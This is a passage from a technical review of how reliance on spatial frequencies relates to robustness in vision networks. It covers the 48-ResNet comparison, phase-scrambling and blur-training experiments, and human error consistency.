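Gavrikov and Keuper tested whether such measures predict generalisation across their 48 ResNet-50s, which were trained on ImageNet without additional photographs. The training methods included data augmentation, adversarial training, learning without labels and newer training recipes. To measure a model's low-frequency reliance, they applied four low-pass filters to the images, with cutoffs from 10% to 40% of the highest frequency, or about 11 to 45 cpi. They then divided the model's average accuracy on the filtered images by its accuracy on unfiltered images. They measured high-frequency reliance in the equivalent way, using high-pass filters.

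They related these measures, and the three properties of the critical-band channel, to accuracy in four kinds of test. The correlations used ranks, so a relation did not have to be a straight line to count. These were the results over all 48 networks:

| Networks with | Ordinary test photographs | Corrupted and unusually hard photographs | Sketches, cartoons and altered styles | Adversarial attacks |
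|---|---|---|---|---|
| More low-frequency reliance | No clear relation | No clear relation | No clear relation | Did better |
| More high-frequency reliance | Did better | Did better | Did better | Did worse |
| Narrower channels | Did better | Did better | Weak relation | Did worse |
| Higher channel centres | No relation | No relation | No relation | No relation |

No measure predicted good results in all four columns. The result for high frequencies contradicts the common view that networks generalise badly because they use fine detail. However, accuracy rose steeply only between networks that could use no high-frequency content and those that could use a little, then levelled off or fell. Even the network that relied most on high frequencies recognised only 9% of photographs from that content alone. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the advantage may come from frequency shortcuts shared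 by the datasets, although they consider this unlikely because the test sets were so different.

The evidence that channel width predicts generalisation is weaker. The relation appeared in a version of the masking test with 1,000 classes and a normalised threshold. With the original 16 classes, width did not predict generalisation across the 48 networks under either threshold. Width is therefore a poor basis for choosing a network.

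Some of the weaker relations may also be due to chance. Combining six measures (including shape bias), four kinds of test and three groupings of the networks gives 72 correlations. At the study's 5% significance level, about four would appear significant even if no relation existed.

Shape bias had a strong negative relation with accuracy on ordinary photographs, but this relation may change with a better test of shape bias. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) examined networks trained to follow shape. The usual test, which uses images such as the cat with elephant skin, did not detect a significant increase in their preference for shape (p = 0.181), but a revised test did (p = 0.018).

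### Why the earlier correlations weakened

Earlier comparisons, including the one by Subramanian and colleagues, often mixed network designs. If one design tends to have narrow channels and also generalises well for some unrelated reason, channel width will correlate with generalisation even if width has no effect. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) found that the relation between accuracy on ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 images can differ between network designs, and fitted a separate line to each design. Fixing the design, as in the 48-network study, removes this source of correlation.

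Adversarially trained networks can create a trend on their own, because any two quantities that change with attack strength will correlate across networks trained at different strengths, whether or not one affects the other. In one series, as the maximum attack strength allowed in training rose from 0 to 5, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.1% on ordinary photographs and from 40.9% to 30.7% on ImageNet-C. Over the same range, the channel widened and high-frequency reliance nearly vanished.

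Separating the adversarially trained networks from the rest partly reconciles the two studies, because combining the groups hides the trends within each. Among the networks without adversarial training, Gavrikov and Keuper found that those relying more on low frequencies did moderately better on everything except ordinary photographs. This agrees with Li and colleagues' findings for networks trained against corruptions. Among the adversarially trained networks, more reliance on low frequencies lowered accuracy on corrupted photographs and helped against attacks only up to a point.

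A single benchmark can be misleading too. Robustness to attacks was unrelated to performance on most of the other tests, so a measure that predicts this robustness may not predict anything else. Even an average over many corruptions depends on which ones it includes. In the CIFAR-10 results above, noise training raised average accuracy over 15 corruptions by 5.6 points. Without the three corruptions that are kinds of noise, the gain would be 0.8 points.

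Finally, some published scores are based on inconsistently prepared images. ImageNet-C photographs are already 224 pixels wide, but some researchers resize and crop them again, which changes their frequency content. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore reran every benchmark on the same system.

### Newer models

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues obtained the strongest correlations for CLIP. They kept a photograph's phases, gradually replaced its amplitudes with those of another photograph, and recorded how soon and how erratically a model's answer changed. CLIP models that were less sensitive to this replacement did better on shifted images, and sensitivity often explained at least 90% of the variance in performance.

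The 33 CLIP models, however, were not independent, because they came from only three networks. They were made by blending each network's original weights with its weights after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Many properties change smoothly as the proportions of such a blend change, so high correlations are to be expected. Across the paper's other experiments, on three CIFAR-10 network designs with different training and pruning methods, no measure was consistently the best predictor. Even ordinary accuracy failed to predict results under several middle- and high-frequency corruptions.

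Models can differ in overall sensitivity as well as in how that sensitivity is distributed over frequencies. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) added the same Gaussian noise to the inputs of several ViT-B/16 models. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 87.7% for a model trained on ImageNet, but from 91.2% to 58.5% for OpenAI's CLIP. The paper points to channel normalisation, because CLIP divides pixel values by smaller constants, which makes the same noise larger when it enters the network.

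This can't be the whole explanation, because normalisation enlarges the photograph by the same factor as the noise. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet also lost only about 20 points, so training must matter too. The sensitivities in the overlap score need to stay in units of error at a stated noise strength, because scaling them to sum to 1 would hide such differences.

A measure without frequency analysis may predict failure equally well. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far nine common kinds of image editing, such as compression and brightness changes, moved the embeddings of six large models from OpenAI and Meta. The models were generally not robust, and this movement helped predict the loss of accuracy in later tasks. An overlap score is worth the extra effort only if it predicts better than embedding movement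 does.

No study seems to have tested current encoders, such as DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, on several kinds of shift while holding the design fixed, as the 48-network comparison did. It is therefore unknown whether these encoders also benefit from some reliance on high frequencies.

### Sketches and new backgrounds

Spectra are most informative about corruptions because each corrupted image has a clean original to subtract. A sketch of a dog or a photograph of a cow on a beach has no such original, so one can only compare the average spectrum of the new images with that of the old ones. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues had to do this for CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of photographs for the CIFAR-10 classes. They found that it differed from the original set mainly at low frequencies, as brightness and contrast changes do. This similarity may mean little, because they measured the spectrum of the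 difference between paired images for those corruptions, but the difference between two average spectra for the new photographs.

The difference between two spectra also ignores phase, so it would predict no harm from scrambling the phases of every test photograph. It can overestimate harm too, since replacing the lawn behind a cow with sand may change the spectrum a great deal without affecting a network that relies only on the cow. A network that has learned to associate cows with grass would fail, but because the grass is missing, not because of the sand's spatial frequencies.

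Sketches replace shading and texture with thin lines, which changes the spectrum, but they also remove colour and distort proportions. In the 48-network study, networks that relied more on high frequencies did better on sketches and similar images, but this doesn't show that the changed spectrum caused the errors. One can test that by giving ordinary photographs the average spectrum of the sketches while keeping the photographs' own phases. If accuracy hardly falls, the spectrum is not the main cause of the errors.

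For such shifts, measuring accuracy directly is usually better than predicting it. With 400 labelled images from the new setting, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points.

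## Changing the band a network relies on to test cause and effect

When robust networks rely on different frequencies from fragile ones, the reliance may cause the robustness, result from it, or share a cause with it. Comparing trained networks can't distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter has to change which frequencies a network relies on and measure whether its robustness also changes.

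Such an experiment has to show that the manipulation changed the reliance profile as intended on ordinary, unaltered images. Otherwise, a lack of effect may only mean that the manipulation failed. The outcome should then change with the profile, and change more when the manipulation is stronger. The effect sizes also have to be consistent across networks. If a small shift in reliance explains a large gain in robustness in one set of networks, a larger forced shift in another set should produce at least as large a gain.

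### Networks guided by brain activity

The most thorough experiment of this kind starts with networks from *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024). Each ResNet-18 learned simultaneously to classify photographs and to reproduce the activity they evoke in one region of the human brain. Brain scans covered far too few images for this training, so the researchers first trained a separate model for each region to predict its activity for any image. The seven regions range from V1 to the temporal-occipital area (TO), which lies much further along the pathway for object recognition.

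All seven guided networks resisted adversarial attacks better than the controls, and resistance generally rose along the pathway. Guiding a network with random targets, or with the brain activity for a different photograph, didn't produce this gain, so the extra training task alone can't explain it.

A shift towards coarse structure was a plausible explanation. Li and colleagues had found lower reversal frequencies in a network guided by mouse V1, and *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) suggests that lowering units' preferred frequencies may make networks more robust.

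In their 2026 paper, Shao and colleagues first checked whether the guided networks' reliance had changed. They measured how the power of successful attacks was spread over six frequency bands and correlated each network's change in a band with its gain in robustness. Four bands showed a significant rank correlation:

| Band (cpi) | Correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
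| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

The correlation of 0.98 for the band around the human channel is striking, but it comes from only ten networks, seven of which have a natural order. Any property that changes steadily from V1 to TO will have a high rank correlation with robustness. The shares of attack power also add up to 100%, so a fall above 56 cpi forces a rise somewhere else. (With six bands tested, the result for 7–14 cpi, at p = 0.033, could easily be due to chance.)

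### Selective phase scrambling

To force a preference for one band, Shao and colleagues trained new ResNet-18s on 50 ImageNet classes and altered some of the training photographs as follows:

1. Take the Fourier transform of each colour channel, which gives an amplitude A and a phase φ for every pair (u, v).
2. Choose a mask M(u, v) that is 1 where the phases should survive and 0 where they should not.
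3. Draw a random phase φ_r for every pair.
4. Mix the two phases: φ′ = the angle of M·exp(iφ) + (1 − M)·exp(iφ_r).
5. Combine φ′ with the original amplitude A, invert the transform and gently limit any pixel values that fall outside the permitted range.
6. Do this to 30% of the training images for a weak bias or 50% for a strong one, and leave the test images alone.

Step 4 adds two arrows, one of length M at the original phase and one of length 1 − M at a random phase. At M = 0.8, the sum can't point more than arcsin(0.2/0.8) ≈ 14.5 degrees away from the original phase, so the structure survives almost intact. At M = 0.5, the new phase lies halfway between the original and the random one. The image keeps its power spectrum throughout, but outside the protected band its energy no longer forms edges or objects.

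For the band from 28 to 56 cpi, the mask is a bell on an octave axis:

M(f) = exp(−[log₂(f/1.75) − 4.5]² / 2σ²), with σ = 0.4246.

The mask peaks at 39.6 cpi and falls to half its peak at 28 and 56 cpi. The paper's formula has log₂ f instead of log₂(f/1.75), which would put the peak at 2^4.5 ≈ 22.6 cpi. The mistake is probably only in the text, because the trained networks did rely more on the intended band, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the mask first.

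Three other conditions used masks that protected low frequencies. In the first, the mask kept only the phases below about 3.5 cpi. In the second, it was shaped like a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, a value taken from Li and colleagues' experiments. This blur halves the amplitude at 4 cpi on their 32-pixel images but at 28 cpi on a 224-pixel image, so the mask protects much more than coarse structure. The third condition mixed blur-shaped masks of different widths, and its strong version altered 80% of the images.

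### Why scrambling works better than filtering

Filtering out the unwanted bands does little to stop a network using them, though it seems simpler than scrambling them. Low-pass images have no high-band content h, so training on them can't correct the weight w that the network gives h, as in the earlier example of the out-of-focus camera. Using h also still lowers the error on the unfiltered images in the training set. In a scrambled image, h keeps its energy but is unrelated to the class. If the network minimises squared error, h then adds w²·Var(h) to the expected error, which pushes w towards zero.

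Shao and colleagues repeated their experiment using filters and got a less precise result, as expected from this argument. The filter for 28 to 56 cpi shifted reliance only slightly, and the filter for the lowest band raised reliance most in octaves outside that band. None of the networks trained on filtered images became more robust.

### What happened to robustness

Scrambling moved reliance as intended, but robustness did not follow the correlations:

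| Phases protected during training | Adversarial robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 28–56 cpi | Clearly lower, and lower still with the stronger bias |
| Low frequencies (three versions) | The same or slightly higher |
| 28–56 cpi in some images, below 3.5 cpi in others | Lower |

The third condition reproduced the guided networks' shift towards both bands at once, and it still made the networks less robust. So the correlation of 0.98 does not mean that relying on 28 to 56 cpi protects a network.

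The researchers also reversed the masks to scramble only one band. Scrambling the middle band, 28 to 56 cpi, lowered robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cpi lowered it more. The middle band may contain something useful for robustness, but it isn't uniquely important.

Relying on low frequencies did improve robustness a little. However, the guided networks had started from pretrained weights and the scrambled ones from scratch, so Shao and colleagues retrained two of the low-frequency conditions with the guided networks' recipe. One protected only the lowest band. Its reliance shifted about twice as far as the guided networks' did, but it was no more robust than any of them. The other used the mixture of blur-shaped masks. Its reliance shifted up to four times as far, and it became as robust as the network guided by the lateral-occipital area (LO).

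The paper calls these gains modest, although the second is slightly larger than that suggests. In the 2024 study, the LO-guided network was more robust than those guided by V1, V2 and V4, with hardly any shift towards low frequencies. Relying on low frequencies can therefore add some robustness, but it can't be the main reason brain guidance works.

One reason a network's robustness to attack can change without its reliance profile changing is that the profile contains only each frequency's share of the gradient. If training halved the gradient at every frequency, an attack would need roughly twice the strength, but the profile would stay the same. The 2024 study found that the error of guided networks changes more slowly around each image, which fits a general drop in sensitivity. Anyone who reports a profile should therefore also report the total size of the gradient.

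### The geometric explanation

Shao and colleagues propose that robustness depends on how a network arranges its responses to different objects. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) use the term object manifold for the set of responses to one object as conditions such as its position or lighting vary, in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*. If each manifold is compact and a flat boundary can separate it from the others, a small change to the image is less likely to push the response across the boundary.

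A network that learns such an arrangement will give more weight to features that differ between objects but stay stable when one object moves or turns. Many of these features may happen to lie at low and middle frequencies. On this view, the frequency preference is a by-product of learning these features, and training a network to prefer a band steers it toward those frequencies without determining which features it extracts.

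To test part of this idea, the researchers measured the distances between a network's responses to 1,000 photographs and compared them with the corresponding distances in one person's brain areas V1, V4 and TO. Most scrambled networks resembled the brain no more than ordinary ones did. Only the strong mixture of blur-shaped masks increased the resemblance to V1 and V4, and this increase was small, far below that of the guided networks.

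This supports the claim that frequency reliance alone doesn't produce a brain-like arrangement, but the 2026 experiments didn't manipulate the arrangement. The paper cites earlier work in which imposing only coarse features of the brain's geometry reproduced the pattern of robustness gains. That is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show which geometric property matters.

The scrambling results come from one small network design and 50 classes. They also concern the octave from 28 to 56 cpi, whereas the later refit of the human data puts the centre of the human channel between 14 and 19 cpi. No condition tested a selective bias towards that lower range. Shao and colleagues also suggest that frequency preferences may help only if they are built into a network's units. Li and colleagues increased robustness by putting a fixed blur in front of the network, but such a layer also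 changes the gradients that the attacks use.

### Training on blurred images

Blur training is a less selective intervention, but experiments on it cover more networks and more kinds of image damage. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight convolutional designs in three ways. Standard networks received only clear images. Weak-blur networks received 69% clear images and the rest blurred, with stronger blurs less common. These proportions were based on how often objects are out of focus in everyday life. For strong-blur networks, clear images and blurs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels each made up a fifth of the training set.

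Blur training lowered the preferred frequencies of individual units, and strong blur lowered them most. It also raised shape bias, which exceeded 60% in the strong-blur networks. Accuracy improved under 14 of 19 kinds of image corruption, especially noise and other kinds of blur. Strong blur didn't help with contrast reduction, fog, snow or frost, so blur training has the same trade-off as noise training.

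Blur made the networks slightly more robust to adversarial attacks. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 19.6% with strong blur. This attack is very weak, with a limit about a sixteenth of the common 4/255, yet the networks with strong blur still misclassified about four out of five images. Under a limit on the summed squared change, accuracy was 4.5% for standard networks, 7.1% with weak blur and 12.0% with strong blur. Robustness therefore increased with the amount of blur, as expected if the effect is causal.

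This experiment shows that training on blurred images improves robustness. It is less certain that the improvement comes from a change in which frequencies the networks rely on. The experiment measured the tuning of units, which can change without affecting what a network's answers depend on. The networks were also trained on images with missing information, which could itself explain the improvement.

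### Training schedules modelled on infants

Infants at first see blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless images. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) turns measurements of human visual development from birth to age 25 into a training schedule. Blur decreases and colour increases with simulated age. To model contrast, the schedule removes every Fourier component whose power is below a threshold, which also falls with simulated age.

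A ResNet-50 trained with the balanced version of this schedule reached a shape bias of about 0.85, compared with 0.34 for ordinary training. Under the strongest projected gradient descent attack, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. When the researchers trained networks with each part of the schedule alone, contrast development gave a shape bias of 0.73 and blur gave 0.41, although each figure comes from a single training run.

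Lu and colleagues conclude that contrast matters much more than blur. However, power falls steeply with frequency in photographs, so the power threshold they use to reduce contrast removes mostly fine detail. Their contrast manipulation is therefore also a low-pass filter, with a cutoff that varies from image to image. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity, so the networks spent more of their training under this filter than under blur. A fairer comparison would add a blur that matches the contrast manipulation in how much power it removes at each frequency and how long it lasts.

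*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to networks that learn without labels. One schedule reduces blur from 4 pixels to 0 in five stages, and another adds colour in five stages. The reported error score on corrupted images was 86.9% with the blur schedule and 84.8% with the colour schedule, compared with 90.8% for training on full-colour images throughout. Adding colour gradually helped slightly more than reducing blur, even though it hardly changes an image's spatial frequencies. A gain from a blur schedule is therefore weak evidence that spatial frequency is the cause.

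Combining both schedules with a rule that neighbouring video frames should produce similar responses lowered the score to 72.0%. The order of the stages also mattered. When Cai and colleagues shuffled the stages of the colour schedule, the score rose to 87.3%, and when they reversed them, it rose to 94.1%. Part of that last increase may come from the images used last in training, because a reversed schedule ends with nearly grey ones. Lu and colleagues likewise found a lower shape bias after shuffling their schedule.

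*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023), however, found little benefit in moving from blurred to sharp images during training. Networks trained on a constant mixture of the two tolerated blur best. Jang and Tong cite their own earlier result that networks trained on blurred images first and sharp ones later soon forget how to recognise blurred objects. The blurred-to-sharp schedules that did help also changed contrast, colour or the training objective, which may explain the difference. For someone who only wants a network that tolerates blur, including blurred images until the end of training is the safer choice.

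### Blurring the image at test time

Changing the input of a trained network avoids retraining, and the experimenter knows exactly which frequencies are missing. Wolff and colleagues used this method to explain why Imagen, a model that generates images from text, makes unusually human-like errors when used as a classifier. They pointed to its first step, which shrinks each image to 64 × 64 pixels and so leaves at most 32 cpi along each axis. Earlier work had credited Imagen's generative training.

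The outcome they measured is error consistency, the degree to which two observers fail on the same images beyond what chance would produce. If observers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ made their errors independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share

p_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

of the images. With p_obs as the share on which they actually agree in this way, error consistency is

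κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The benchmark computes κ separately for each person and each condition, then averages the results:

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
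| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blur of 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 73% |

Shrinking the images was enough to raise OpenCLIP's error consistency above Imagen's without any generative training, so generative training isn't needed to explain that score. It may still have an effect, and ruling that out would require testing Imagen on full-resolution images.

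The other two filters had an advantage because Wolff and colleagues chose them using the benchmark itself. They fitted the learned filter's 12,544 parameters on all of the benchmark's images, which number fewer than 12,000. They restricted it to smooth, sparse solutions to limit overfitting, but 0.38 is still best read as an upper bound. The resizing test is fairer because Imagen's design had already fixed the size.

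Lower accuracy alone can't explain the rise in κ. If we simplify by treating the table as a single condition and one person with 72% accuracy, OpenCLIP's κ of 0.28 corresponds to agreement on 72.9% of the images. Losing six points of accuracy through random errors would then lower κ to about 0.24. With the blur, κ instead rose to 0.37, so the new errors must have fallen largely on images that people also got wrong.

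A high κ is still a different goal from high accuracy. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the best possible score on this benchmark is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%, while a model that made no errors would score 0. The best possible score is higher than the human average of 0.43 because a model's answers can be a compromise between those of people who disagree.

### The contrast sensitivity function

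Wolff and colleagues think the blur works because it imitates what people could see when the benchmark showed them each image for 200 milliseconds. The contrast sensitivity function describes this limit on their vision. For each spatial frequency, it gives the reciprocal of the lowest contrast at which people can detect a grating. If the lowest contrast they can detect is 1%, their sensitivity is 100.

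They calculated the function from a formula that Kelly published in 1979:

G(f, v) = k·v·f²·exp(−2f/s), with k = 6.1 + 7.3·|log(v/3)|³ and s = 45.9/(v + 2).

Here v is the speed at which the pattern moves across the retina, in degrees per second. At a fixed speed, the curve peaks at f = s, which is about 21 for a slow drift of 0.15 degrees per second. The paper states f in cycles per degree, but 21 cycles per degree is several times too high for a human peak. If f is in radians per degree, the peak is a realistic 21/(2π) ≈ 3.4 cycles per degree, so anyone using the formula should first multiply frequencies in cycles per degree by 2π.

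A brief flash contains many temporal frequencies f_t, each of which corresponds to a speed of f_t divided by the spatial frequency in cycles per degree. With S as the sensitivity at each combination, the function for a flash of duration T is

S_flash(f) = √( ∫ S(f, f_t)² · T² · sinc²(π f_t T) df_t ).

For T = 0.2 seconds and the corrected units, the contrast sensitivity function peaks at about 3 cycles per degree and falls to half its peak by about 7. This is similar to the cutoff of a 2.5-pixel blur, which halves the amplitude at 5.6 cycles per degree in an image 3 degrees and 224 pixels wide. The fit in the paper also gave about 2.5 pixels as the best blur. When the researchers used the contrast sensitivity function as the filter instead, error consistency was 0.365, almost the same as with the blur.

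The fit is less informative about fine detail than this agreement suggests. It weights errors by 1/f², because photographs have most of their power at low frequencies. About two thirds of the weight falls below 1 cycle per degree, and only 3% falls above 9.3 cycles per degree (28 cpi at this image size). Thresholds also measure what people can barely detect, not how strongly they see a clearly visible pattern.

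### Does the blur remove the band that people need?

A Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ passes a share exp(−2π²σ²f²/N²) of the amplitude at f cpi in an image N pixels wide. For σ = 2.5 and N = 224, this gives:

| Frequency (cpi) | Amplitude that remains |
|---|---|
| 14 | 62% |
| 19 | 41% |
| 28 | 15% |
| 39.6 | 2% |
| 56 | Less than 0.1% |

Only about 0.3% of a typical photograph's energy between 28 and 56 cpi survives. Subramanian and colleagues found that noise in this octave disrupts human recognition most, so it seems odd that a network should behave more like people after losing that octave.

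The location of the human channel probably explains much of the conflict. If its centre lies between 14 and 19 cpi, as the more reliable refit of the same data suggests, the blur leaves about half the amplitude there.

A difference in viewing size could reduce the conflict further. The benchmark's images were 3 degrees wide. If the masking experiment's images were 12 degrees wide, the 2/3 power rule would lower the centre from 39.6 cpi to about 25 cpi at 3 degrees, where the blur passes 22%. This correction is a guess, because the sizes of the masking experiment's images are unknown.

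Viewing time also differed. It was unlimited in the masking experiment, but in the benchmark a noise pattern replaced each image after 200 milliseconds and interrupted further processing. By Kelly's formula, sensitivity at 28 cpi was then only about a fifth of its peak. Yancy and colleagues also used 200 milliseconds and found a channel of about the usual width, so short viewing doesn't abolish the channel. It is unknown how far short viewing moves the channel's centre.

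The two experiments also test different things, since masking disturbs a band and blurring removes it. Jang and Tong note that blur that weakens everything above about 6 cpi impairs human recognition but doesn't abolish it, so people can evidently fall back on coarser structure. Wolff and colleagues blurred the images only for the network, so their result shows that OpenCLIP uses fine detail in a way that makes its errors less like human ones, but not that people ignore that detail.

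The blur made OpenCLIP's errors more consistent with people's but lowered its accuracy by six points, which fits this reading. The missing frequencies had therefore helped it to name objects, including some that people got wrong. Error consistency rose for all kinds of distortion, so the blur did more than clean up the benchmark's noisy images.

One experiment could settle most of this. It would show people the same photographs at 3 degrees for 200 milliseconds, once with the octave from 28 to 56 cpi removed and once with noise added to that octave, and repeat both for the octave from 14 to 28 cpi. Starting from the intact photographs, it would also remove each octave from the network's input only and have the network classify the results. A control would lower the network's accuracy by the same amount in another way. If removing 28 to 56 cpi hardly affects people but still makes the network's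 errors more like theirs, the blur and masking results are compatible.
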